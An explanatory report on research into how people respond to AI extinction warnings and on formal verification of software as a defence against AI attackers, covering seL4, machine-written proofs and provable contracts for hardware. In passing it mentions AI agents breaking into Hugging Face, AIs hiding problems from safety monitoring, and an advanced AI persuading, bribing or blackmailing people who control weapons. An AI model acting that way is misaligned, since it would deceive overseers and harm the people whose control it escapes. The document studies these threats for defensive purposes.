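In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared ten arguments for worrying about AI. The researchers asked Americans how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, showed each person one argument, and asked again. Some participants read a control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Even if the arguments had no effect, a split that uneven would turn up in roughly one poll in fifteen.

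Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised participants' estimates most. An appeal to expert opinion did worst, which is a problem for campaigns that rely on signed statements. But that text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, while participants started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, so some of them may have moved towards the experts. The control argument, which was about music, came third from the bottom at raising estimates but third from the top when participants rated how compelling it was, perhaps because it was a good argument on its own subject.

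The result most relevant to false security came from an early round of about 40 people, in which each argument had counterarguments listed under it. Of these people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates went up overall. So printing a warning with its rebuttals may leave readers less worried than before they read either. This evidence is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign people to rounds, and they described the exercise as "small and scrappy". They also found that people gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number, so the form of the question may have mattered more than the argument.

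Counterarguments had no such effect at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares gave a short talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and afterwards. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies go largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

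The results may differ because Soares was there to answer the objections, whereas nobody answered the counterarguments in the AI Impacts poll. The Harvard survey cannot show this, because it had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and only about half of them completed both surveys. One of the two researchers was also the speaker.

### Stories against arguments

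Only one small study directly compared a story about losing control of AI with general arguments. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 people in the United States read one of four texts, then asked how the text had affected their concern about catastrophic risks. Twenty were Wilson's friends and relatives, and the rest were paid volunteers. Answers ranged from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned).

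| Text | Average change in concern |
|---|---|
| A story of gradual loss of control | 1.88 |
| Experts' warnings | 1.52 |
| A child who must hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company | 1.36 |
| AIs that pursue their goals too literally | 1.24 |

The story ranked first, but differences this large would appear about 18% of the time if all four texts worked equally well. The question also invited people to report a change, and the story took more than twice as long to read as the experts' warnings. Its plot resembles Paul Christiano's scenario and involves no decisive weapon. One character says that safety incidents are decreasing, and another replies that the AIs may just be getting better at hiding problems. The most alarming of the four texts therefore contained a warning against a false sense of security, though Wilson did not test whether readers absorbed this warning.

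In a much larger study, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues wrote short accounts of several AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. They wrote two versions of each account, one about a single victim and one giving statistics on the scale of the problem. They measured the concern of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia before and after each person read one account. Every account raised concern, but the single-victim versions raised it slightly more than the statistical ones, by 0.06 points on the study's scale (p = 0.016). Participants also found the single-victim versions more vivid, and in the researchers' statistical model this accounted for the difference in concern. A figure caption in the paper reverses the vividness result, apparently by mistake.

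None of these risks was extinction, which has had no victims so far. But the most compelling account described an invented person harmed in the future by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, so a victim does not have to be real to have an effect. The finding fits the older idea that people will spend more to save an identified person than a statistical one, which *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) set out to explain. That idea has become less secure. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated a well-known experiment in which donors gave more to one named child than in response to figures about hunger, and reported finding no such effect.

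Stories seem to work better when the reader is the victim. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps people write a story about how an event would affect their own lives. One experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about cuts to science funding, and its story began with a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert's story about the same issue, and others used the system to write about something unrelated.

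Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in the two experiments. It also raised support for the relevant policies, by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for protecting satellites. The average writer was more supportive of protecting satellites than about 70% of those who read the expert's story. For science funding, the writers hardly differed from people who had written about something else entirely, so a story can make a danger feel closer without changing what people want done about it.

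The satellite experiment also illustrates how such studies leave out a story's effect on people's worry about other threats. Participants imagined an attack on satellites and then said how much they supported protecting satellites. Supporting that narrow fix is a reasonable response to the story. But the researchers did not ask whether participants had become more or less worried about attacks on power stations or hospitals, which would have been much better evidence about false security.

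A real event may persuade people who dismiss invented ones. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious ran dial tests, focus groups in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about each sentence they hear. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard about, and catastrophic risks stopped seeming like scaremongering to them. Engagious gives no scores or sample size, and the consultants had also changed other parts of the script, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the incident. The result is consistent with the poor showing of expert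 opinion in the AI Impacts poll.

Participants in the first round supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some, such as requiring companies to report incidents, would help against many routes to extinction. Campaigners may not need to persuade people about the risk of extinction to get measures that make it less likely.

### Extinction and people's other worries

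In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Campaigners who want to mobilise the public might conclude from this that they should not mention extinction at all.

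This method ranks messages against one another and does not measure how worried anyone became. The messages also differed more in subject than in level of detail. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, which suggests that naming a familiar danger helps, but a short anecdote, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did very badly. Trippenbach and colleagues advise starting with everyday harms and using the resulting pressure to win audits and safety tests that would also help against catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign could stall at shallow measures, such as parental controls, that pacify the public, creating a false sense of security without any extinction scenario.

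Critics of extinction warnings fear instead that these warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States. Participants saw five news items about existential risks, five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential items raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale after the existential items, but the difference disappeared in the third experiment, which had more participants.

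The items were headlines with a sentence or so of text, and none told a story with steps. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that false security arises because people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more worry about one danger leaves less for others. Concern about one AI risk seems able to rise while concern about the others stays the same. The experiments do not show what happens to concern about the other risks when someone appears to solve the first problem.

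People can also be concerned about a risk without wanting to act on it. In the poll by Jain, a quarter of American voters considered extinction through AI likely but did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common reason people gave for rejecting the 2023 one-sentence warning was that other things mattered more. About 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 5% said it could not cause harm. A concrete scenario mainly addresses the last two objections.

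### Why detail can make an event seem likelier

The best-known evidence that stories mislead comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983). They described a woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In this error, called the conjunction effect, the combination feels more probable because the extra detail fits the description.

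Professional forecasters made the same mistake about world events. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The first group's typical estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%. The invasion gave a reason for the break, much as Sable's disease gives governments a reason to give an AI more computers. Far fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 such cases would fit each description, so a writer who wants readers to judge a scenario soberly could put it in those terms.

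Just imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the American presidential election of 1976, John Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others Jimmy Carter. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the others did. But when Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine having an invented disease, the effect depended on the symptoms. Imagining the disease made it seem more likely if the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely if they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. By this reasoning, a story about robots or a pandemic should raise readers' estimates of the risk, while one about molecular machines might lower them, even among readers who have no opinion about the chemistry.

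Lists can inflate estimates too. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students for the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Tversky and Koehler called splitting a category this way unpacking. It reminds people of possibilities that a general label leaves out. Here it brought estimates closer to the truth, since more than nine in ten deaths in America were natural. But it also raised estimates for unnatural deaths from 32% to 53%, which was further from the truth. Unpacking therefore raises estimates whether or not they were too low.

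Critch and Tsimerman's five kinds of omnicide are an example of unpacking, so one would expect people to give a higher total probability when they judge each kind separately than when they answer a single question about extinction. But the effect depends on the examples. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that unpacking a category into unusual members could lower its judged probability. People rated death from disease as less likely when the question mentioned a few uncommon diseases before adding "or any other disease". Describing the strangest ways AI could cause extinction may likewise make extinction seem less likely.

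Nick Bostrom argued for a bias of this kind in 2002 but did not test it in an experiment. Most people have met the future mainly in films and novels, he wrote, so they probably overestimate scenarios that make good stories. Hardly any film shows humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and no heroes. He thought people should correct for this by giving dull scenarios more credence and dramatic ones less, and that the correction might raise their estimate of the total risk. The good-story bias therefore predicts that people will fear the wrong things, not simply that they will fear too much, and that a slow loss of control like the one Christiano describes will get less attention than an attack by robots.

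*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that when experts estimate these risks, one group should write the catastrophe narratives and a separate group of underwriters should estimate how probable and how costly each would be. Because the underwriters did not invent the stories, they can be sceptical of one that its creators have come to find convincing. Ordinary readers, by contrast, usually get the story and the estimate from the same person.

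### What people miss in an incomplete list

A story gives people a false sense of security only if they overlook what it leaves out, and a 1978 experiment shows how easily this happens. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree, a branching diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine trouble, vandalism and all other problems. People estimated how often each would be the cause, and attributed about 8% of failures to the "all other problems" branch.

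Other participants saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and vandalism, which now belonged under "all other problems". Going by the estimates from the full tree, that branch should have risen to about 47%, but people gave it only 14% and spread the rest over the causes they could see. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing, though by less.

Later researchers questioned how much of this is forgetfulness. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that people may count a cause missing from the list under a related heading. Someone who remembers the ignition, for example, might put it under engine trouble. The objection is fair for cars but applies less to a list of AI scenarios, because a robot takeover doesn't fit under a heading like engineered disease.

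The fault-tree experiment gives the strongest experimental reason to worry about an article like Toby Walsh's, which reassures readers about four of five scenarios. If people treat such a list as nearly complete, the reassurances will seem to cover most of the danger. However, the same experiment implies that a longer list would help, as would a visible heading for other routes with a number beside it. Fischhoff and colleagues found that asking people to think harder about what was missing only partly improved their answers.

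Both this result and the unpacking effect arise because people give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has named. Listing routes to extinction therefore raises concern about those routes but leaves people underestimating the others. What the writer then says about the listed routes partly determines whether readers end up too worried or too calm.

### Calm after a partial remedy

Flood protection is the classic case of a remedy that makes people careless. The geographer Gilbert White argued in 1945 that levees, the embankments that keep a river in its bed, encourage people to build on land that will still flood occasionally. If a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 10% to 2%, but people then build six times as much behind it, the average yearly damage rises by a fifth. In the same way, a company that has repaired one flaw in its AIs might trust them with more responsibility.

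The carelessness seems to come partly from misunderstanding. In 2012 Jessica Ludy and Matt Kondolf reported a survey of a new suburb in Stockton, California, behind levees built to withstand all but a once-in-a-century flood. The residents were mostly well educated but did not understand that they could be flooded. A 1% chance of flooding each year adds up to about 26% over a 30-year mortgage. But studies of levees are observational, and some people would have built on floodplains without levees because the land is cheap or near a city.

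A second idea, single-action bias, is that people who have taken one step against a danger feel less need to take another. The psychologist Elke Weber described it in 1997 after studying farmers in the American Midwest. Those who believed the climate was changing tended to adapt in one way, such as by changing how they farmed or priced their crops, and seldom in several. They may have felt misplaced relief, but a farmer with little money could also have good reason to stop at one measure.

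Experiments give this idea little support as a general rule. Maki and colleagues (2019) combined studies of whether one environmentally friendly act affects the next, and found average effects close to zero on behaviour and on support for policies. Blanken and colleagues (2014) tried three times to repeat a well-known experiment on moral licensing, the related claim that doing something good makes people feel free to behave worse, and failed each time. During the COVID-19 pandemic some officials feared that masks would make people careless, but Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020) found in earlier trials that people who wore masks washed their hands at least as often as others.

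In these studies people do something themselves, whereas a scenario with a remedy suggests that somebody else could deal with the danger. Research on climate policy comes closer to that situation. David Hagmann and colleagues (2019) ran six experiments in which people considered a carbon tax. Fewer people supported the tax when they could also choose a small measure that would enrol households in green energy by default. Hagmann and colleagues attributed this to false hope that the problem had a painless solution. The effect disappeared when they told participants how little the small measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

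Telling people about a technical remedy has had mixed results. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) found that Americans who read about removing carbon dioxide from the air saw climate change as less of a threat, which weakened their support for cutting emissions. Merk and colleagues (2016) found that Germans who were told about a plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere spent more of their own money on offsetting emissions than people who had not heard of it, perhaps because the plan itself frightened them. A remedy seems to calm people mainly if they find it cheap and pleasant, as a software update or a filter in a ventilation duct would be.

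The one comparable experiment on AI comes from a master's dissertation at Oxford. The student gave 1,200 Americans either no article or one of three about catastrophic AI risk. One was frightening, one was hopeful and described promising work on reducing the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most, the mixed one less and the hopeful one least. All three increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the increases did not differ significantly.

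Hopeful news about remedies therefore weakened the warning's effect but did not eliminate it, and did not make readers want regulation less. This is mildly reassuring for storytellers who want to mention a defence. But the study used only one article of each kind, so other differences between the texts may explain the results, and the student warned that the analysis had many flaws. The hopeful article also described efforts to deal with AI risk in general, so readers who felt calmer after reading it were not necessarily making a mistake, as they would be if they feared robots less because laboratories check DNA orders.

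### An experiment that would settle it

No published study appears to have tested the exact claim that hearing a scenario together with its fix lowers concern about routes to extinction that the fix does not address. Testing it would not be difficult. Researchers would randomly assign people to five groups.

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| A | A text about something unrelated |
| B | A general argument that a superintelligence could defeat humanity |
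| C | A scenario in which an AI uses an engineered disease |
| D | The same scenario, followed by a measure that would block that disease |
| E | The same as D, followed by a reminder that the AI could use other routes |

Afterwards everyone would estimate the total chance of an AI catastrophe, then the chance of one through each of several routes, including some that no text had mentioned. They would have to estimate the total first, because seeing the danger broken down into routes might correct the mistake the researchers were looking for.

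People in D should be less worried about disease than people in C. If they are also less worried about robots or political manipulation, they have a false sense of security. Estimates of total risk can also reveal this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in C put the total at 20% on average, including 6 points for disease. Even a perfect fix should leave D's average at 14% or more. If it is 9%, at least 5 points of the fall are unjustified, and more if people should expect the AI to switch to another route. Comparing D with A would show whether a story with a fix leaves people calmer than no story at all, as the counterarguments in the AI Impacts poll may have done.

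The researchers should use several scenarios and several fixes, so that the result does not depend on one well or badly written text. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) provides a model, with a survey that used 24 scenarios about AI tools, each in two versions. One version described how the tool failed, and in the other participants had to imagine a failure themselves. An extinction study could adapt the second version by asking people in every group to write down how else an AI might succeed. If people in group D thought of fewer ways than those in group B, the story and its fix would have narrowed what they could imagine.

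The effects in this field are small, so the study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, researchers would need about 1,570 people per group, or about 7,850 across all five groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that. A follow-up survey a month later would also be useful, because by then people may have forgotten the reminder in E and remember only vaguely that somebody had found a solution.

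## Formal verification: what a proof about software guarantees

Many takeover stories, including Sable's, involve a break-in, and real AI agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Such intruders usually exploit a bug, a mistake that lets a program do something its makers did not intend. If engineers could prove that software contained no such mistakes, an AI could not get in that way. Vitalik Buterin relied partly on this hope when he argued that defenders could hold out against the AI in *AI 2027*.

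The hope has become more realistic because AI can now write the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI finds and exploits bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer enough. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that several start-ups are building AI systems that verify software in hours or days, which takes human experts years.

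### From specification to checked proof

Programmers normally look for bugs by testing, which means running a program on some inputs and watching for failures. Testing can reveal defects but cannot prove that there are none, as Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* points out. A program that takes only 16 bytes of input has 2^128 possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion per second would need about 10^22 years to test them all. A proof covers all of them at once, much as algebra shows that (a + b)² equals a² + 2ab + b² without trying any numbers. This is possible because programs are "just mathematics in the end", as Klein puts it in *Correct OS kernel?*.

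To formally verify a program, engineers first write its specification. They then build a mathematical model of the program that describes how each instruction changes the computer's memory. Next, a person or an AI writes a proof that the model satisfies the specification for every permitted input. Finally, a separate program, the proof checker, accepts the proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic.

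Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a checker that is only 300 lines long and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. The paper also explains why it helps to break a proof into parts. If a proof requires 40 yes-or-no choices, a blind search faces about a trillion combinations. Splitting it into two independent halves of 20 choices each reduces that to about two million.

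This difference makes AI unusually well suited to the work. Language models often produce confident nonsense, but Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this does no harm here, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. People therefore need to trust only the checker, which is small enough to examine closely. Checkers can have bugs too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the core of Lean, a widely used proof language, several times in different programming languages, so a mistake in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

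### A program that adds up a list

Suppose a program adds up a list of n numbers, in positions 0 to n − 1. The program keeps a counter, i, which starts at 0. As long as i is less than n, the program reads the number in position i, adds it to the total and increases i by one. If it read past the end of the list, it would pick up whatever was next in memory, which might be somebody's password. The specification therefore requires that 0 ≤ i < n whenever the program reads a number from the list.

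The counter i starts at 0 and only goes up, so it is never below 0. The program checks that i is less than n immediately before it reads each item, so i is below n at every read. This proof covers lists of every length and content, including those nobody would think of testing.

If a programmer writes "at most n" instead of "less than n", the second half of the proof fails, because the check now allows i = n, which would let the program read one position past the end. The failed step helps engineers locate the mistake.

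A proof can also go wrong because the model is too simple. Real computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits. If the computer stores i in eight bits, including one for the sign, the largest number it can hold is 127, and adding one gives −128. The program would then read memory far before the start of the list. The model has to include the machine's arithmetic, because "the counter only goes up" is true of ordinary whole numbers but not of numbers stored this way.

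| Version of the program | Does every read stay inside the list? | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Continues while i is less than n | Yes | Nothing unexpected |
| Continues while i is at most n | No | It reads one position past the end |
| Stores i in eight bits, with a sign | Not if the list has more than 127 items | It reads in front of the list |
| Stores i in eight bits, without a sign | Yes | With more than 255 items, i returns to 0 and the program never finishes |
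| Reads nothing and reports a total of 0 | Yes | The total is usually wrong |

The last two versions satisfy the specification, although nobody would want them. Engineers could add requirements that the program finish and give the right total, but somebody has to think of them. Even then, the proof would not cover where the list came from or what people do with the total.

Real specifications have similar gaps. The blog kirancodes.me describes a compression program written in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that never made a file smaller could satisfy that theorem, which also doesn't cover files that an attacker made without the compressor. Still, when the blogger had an AI agent attack the program, more than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified code.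 They did find one in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs, which the proof did not cover.

### Twenty person-years for one kernel

For most of its history, formal verification was far too expensive for ordinary software. The best-known example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. Researchers in Sydney proved that its code always follows a specification of how it should behave. This is a much stronger property than never reading past the end of a list, because the kernel must also do what it is supposed to do, not just avoid certain errors.

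Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 8,700 lines of the kernel in the programming language C, of which the original proof covered 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long, all written by hand. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years. Verification took about 20 of those, or roughly 375 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, verifying a program of ten million lines would take about 27,000 person-years, though part of the effort on seL4 went into tools that later projects could reuse.

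*seL4*, an article on the original proof, states that the proof also assumes the correctness of the hardware, the startup code, some low-level instructions, and the compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine code. The team has since removed some of these assumptions. According to seL4's *Verification*, the proofs now extend to the machine code and show that the kernel does not leak information.

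Some practical evidence suggests that such work keeps attackers out. In about 2015 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA loaded software built with formal methods into a helicopter's flight computer and invited expert hackers to take control of it. They failed repeatedly, even though, according to Brookings, experienced hackers with direct access to a system almost always find a way in. These failed attacks were only another kind of test, though a demanding one.

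### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Libraries are ready-made code that many programs share, so a bug in one can expose every program that uses it. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for testing open-source software. Together, the proofs are about 900 times as long as the original proof for seL4.

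Anthropic avoided much of the work of writing specifications by starting from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of varied inputs to find crashes. Each test already specifies which part of the library to run and counts any crash as a failure, so Claude could turn it into a mathematical statement that the program does not crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Proving that statement covers vastly more inputs than fuzzing can, since a 1,000-byte file alone has about 10^2408 possible contents.

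According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (hidden errors in software), Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test hands data to a library. The proofs were about compiled machine code, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct, and an independent checker called Rocq confirmed them. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, some of which ordinary testing had missed for years. One could make a program write outside its permitted memory while decompressing a file. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, so a test using small files would never have triggered it. Claude repaired bugs and then wrote new proofs for the repaired versions, but those proofs guarantee nothing for people who still run an old version.

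The limit on input size matters because a proof that covered only files of up to one megabyte would be valid but would not rule out the image decoder bug. The proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time and contain all the code they need, running on RISC-V chips in a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. Most phones and servers use other chips, so the proofs do not directly cover the machine code they run, though their owners still benefit from the repaired bugs. The proofs also do not show that the libraries give correct answers. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic warns against calling the verified software free of bugs.

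Google DeepMind attempted a more complicated specification a few weeks later. Its system, AlphaProof Code, verified the central cryptographic code of Signal, whose protocol protects messages in several popular apps. Besides not crashing, this code has to keep messages secret, including those sent before an attacker briefly gets into a phone. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that human experts reviewed every specification. As a check, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure.

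Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proof for part of the Signal protocol has about 6.5 million lines and rests on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust. Experts can concentrate on those lines, 0.4% of the total, and leave the rest to the proof checker. The proof assumes that some basic cryptographic components are correct, and it does not cover the whole app or the phone. UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that DeepMind has not disclosed the cost and that the researchers benefited from Signal's own earlier verification. Four weeks is therefore not a reliable estimate of how long a company starting from scratch would need.

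Even so, writing proofs has become much faster. Anthropic also reports that Claude took 11 days to write a 13-million-line computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a task mathematicians had expected to take years. Writing specifications has not sped up as much. Mathematicians had already stated that theorem in a single line. But Metz points out that someone has to define how an application should behave before an AI can verify it, and designers cannot anticipate everything its users will do.

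### From programs to machines

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Omohundro, an AI researcher in California, had proposed a far more ambitious use of proofs. They started from proof-carrying code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula's 1998 doctoral thesis. A program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof first and does not run the program if the proof is missing or wrong.

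Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this rule from computers to dangerous equipment. They propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware inside a machine checks that an action meets written conditions before the machine can carry it out. A valid proof of safety would be required before a DNA synthesiser could make a sequence, a drone could take off or a data-centre chip could run an AI program. Other contracts would govern how people could change the conditions, for example by voting.

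They illustrate the idea with a concrete scenario from another group's survey of catastrophic risks, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Proof requirements would block the attack at several stages, and the terrorists would have to defeat all of them. To take invented numbers, if four checks each failed independently one time in five, an attack would get past all four about once in 625 attempts. But a flaw in hardware that all the machines shared would make the checks fail together.

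The protection would begin with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, then extend to the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their suppliers. Provable contracts are meant to block one of the shared steps in RAND's study, gaining control of physical systems, so they would do much more than fix software bugs. They would also reduce the danger from persuasion. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that an advanced AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the few people who control a weapon, so they want hardware to enforce the conditions for using it. The chips would erase their secret keys if they detected tampering.

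The most difficult part of the plan concerns AI itself. Today's leading systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. Tegmark and Omohundro think such networks are too messy to verify easily, and expect that the powerful AI people use would generally have to be something else. A neural network would first learn to do a task. Then the same network, or another AI that could examine its internal workings, would turn what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof attached. Humans would remain responsible for the specification, and the makers of powerful hardware would have to ensure that it ran only code with a proof.

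Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need roughly human-level intelligence before it can translate its own knowledge in this way, and that some researchers think this would be too late. The two were right that AI would soon transform theorem proving. When they wrote, a system that could prove 82.6% of the theorems in a standard collection was impressive. Secure hardware has lagged well behind, and nobody has yet turned a leading chatbot into provable code.

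Omohundro returned to the subject in 2024, when he co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Tegmark and others. The paper divides the problem into a model of how an AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification under the model. The guarantee may be a limit on probability. Engineers might prove, for instance, that a machine's chance of causing a certain kind of accident in a year is below one in a million, provided that their model of the machine is accurate. A limit of this kind suits physical infrastructure better than a demand for certainty, because metal fatigues and sensors make errors.

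### Why a proof binds a superintelligence

The comparison between a superintelligence and Magnus Carlsen assumes that a winning move exists. In noughts and crosses, a player who follows the right strategy never loses, whether the opponent is a child, Carlsen or a superintelligence. A correct proof gives a similar guarantee about a program, because an AI, as Tegmark and Omohundro write, "can't do what is provably impossible". If no input within the permitted range can make the adding program read outside its list, an AI cannot find one, however clever it is.

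Ordinary security often depends on how hard a flaw is to find. If human experts have missed a bug for ten years, the system may be well protected against them but have no protection against a superintelligence. A proof's guarantee holds however intelligent the attacker is, as long as its assumptions stay true and the specification rules out the harm that matters.

Proofs also let people use work from an AI they do not trust. This partly answers Abram Demski's objection, in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, that hostile AIs could supply faulty versions of Buterin's defences. A hostile AI could not get a false proof past a sound checker. It could still refuse to write a proof, or write code with a flaw the specification did not cover, but people would not have to judge its sincerity. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker.

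They go further and argue that nothing weaker than proof would be enough. They start from the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in every possible case has a proof. A computer has a finite, if enormous, number of states. If none of the states it can reach breaks a given safety rule, then a proof of this exists, which at worst is a list that checks every state. If at least one of them does break the rule, a sufficiently capable AI may find a way to reach it.

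The argument shows that every safe system has a proof of its safety, but not that anyone could find the proof or that it would be short enough to use. A system without a known proof might therefore still be safe, but its owners would have to rely on evidence such as past behaviour and test results. Tegmark and Omohundro think a superintelligence could manipulate such evidence far more easily than it could fool a proof checker.

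## Why closing one route may buy only limited time

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to cover DNA synthesisers and drones as well as programs. Andrew Dickson, who published a detailed critique of their plan in 2024, thinks this is more than mathematics can do. A proof needs a complete set of written rules to work from, and he argues that computer programs provide one but biology and the physical world do not.

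One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers checked the design of the landing computer with a tool that explores every state the design can reach, so they knew it contained no errors for any permitted input. The check did not cover the descent or the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

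### What the specification leaves out

A specification for a safe DNA synthesiser would have to define which sequences are harmful. Dickson doubts that anyone can write one, because predicting what a new virus does to people would mean simulating the virus and a human body together, perhaps over years. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

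Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that nobody has to predict the effects of every sequence if the machine makes only those that a trusted body has approved with a digital signature. Engineers can specify that the machine must make nothing without a valid signature, and perhaps prove that it meets this specification. This is a good answer, but the people who sign must still judge which sequences are dangerous. The proof would guarantee that the machine makes nothing they have rejected, but it wouldn't help if they approved something dangerous by mistake.

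Omohundro also used bridges as an example. Engineers have precise rules for building them, so they seldom fall down, and an AI could design a bridge and prove that it followed those rules. Another participant answered that the rules work because builders want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and put a weakness where the rules didn't cover it. Omohundro accepted that today's engineering rules would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. He wants engineers to consider everything an adversary could do and prove that none of it would bring the bridge down, which is a far larger task than checking that a design follows existing rules.

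A supporter of proof-carrying code argued that engineers may well be able to prove that a program resists attack, because they have its code, but that proving it will never harm someone else's computer is much harder. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an undiscovered bug in someone's old database, and no specification can list such bugs in advance. If so, proofs are better suited to protecting particular systems than to certifying that an AI is harmless.

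### Hardware and cryptography

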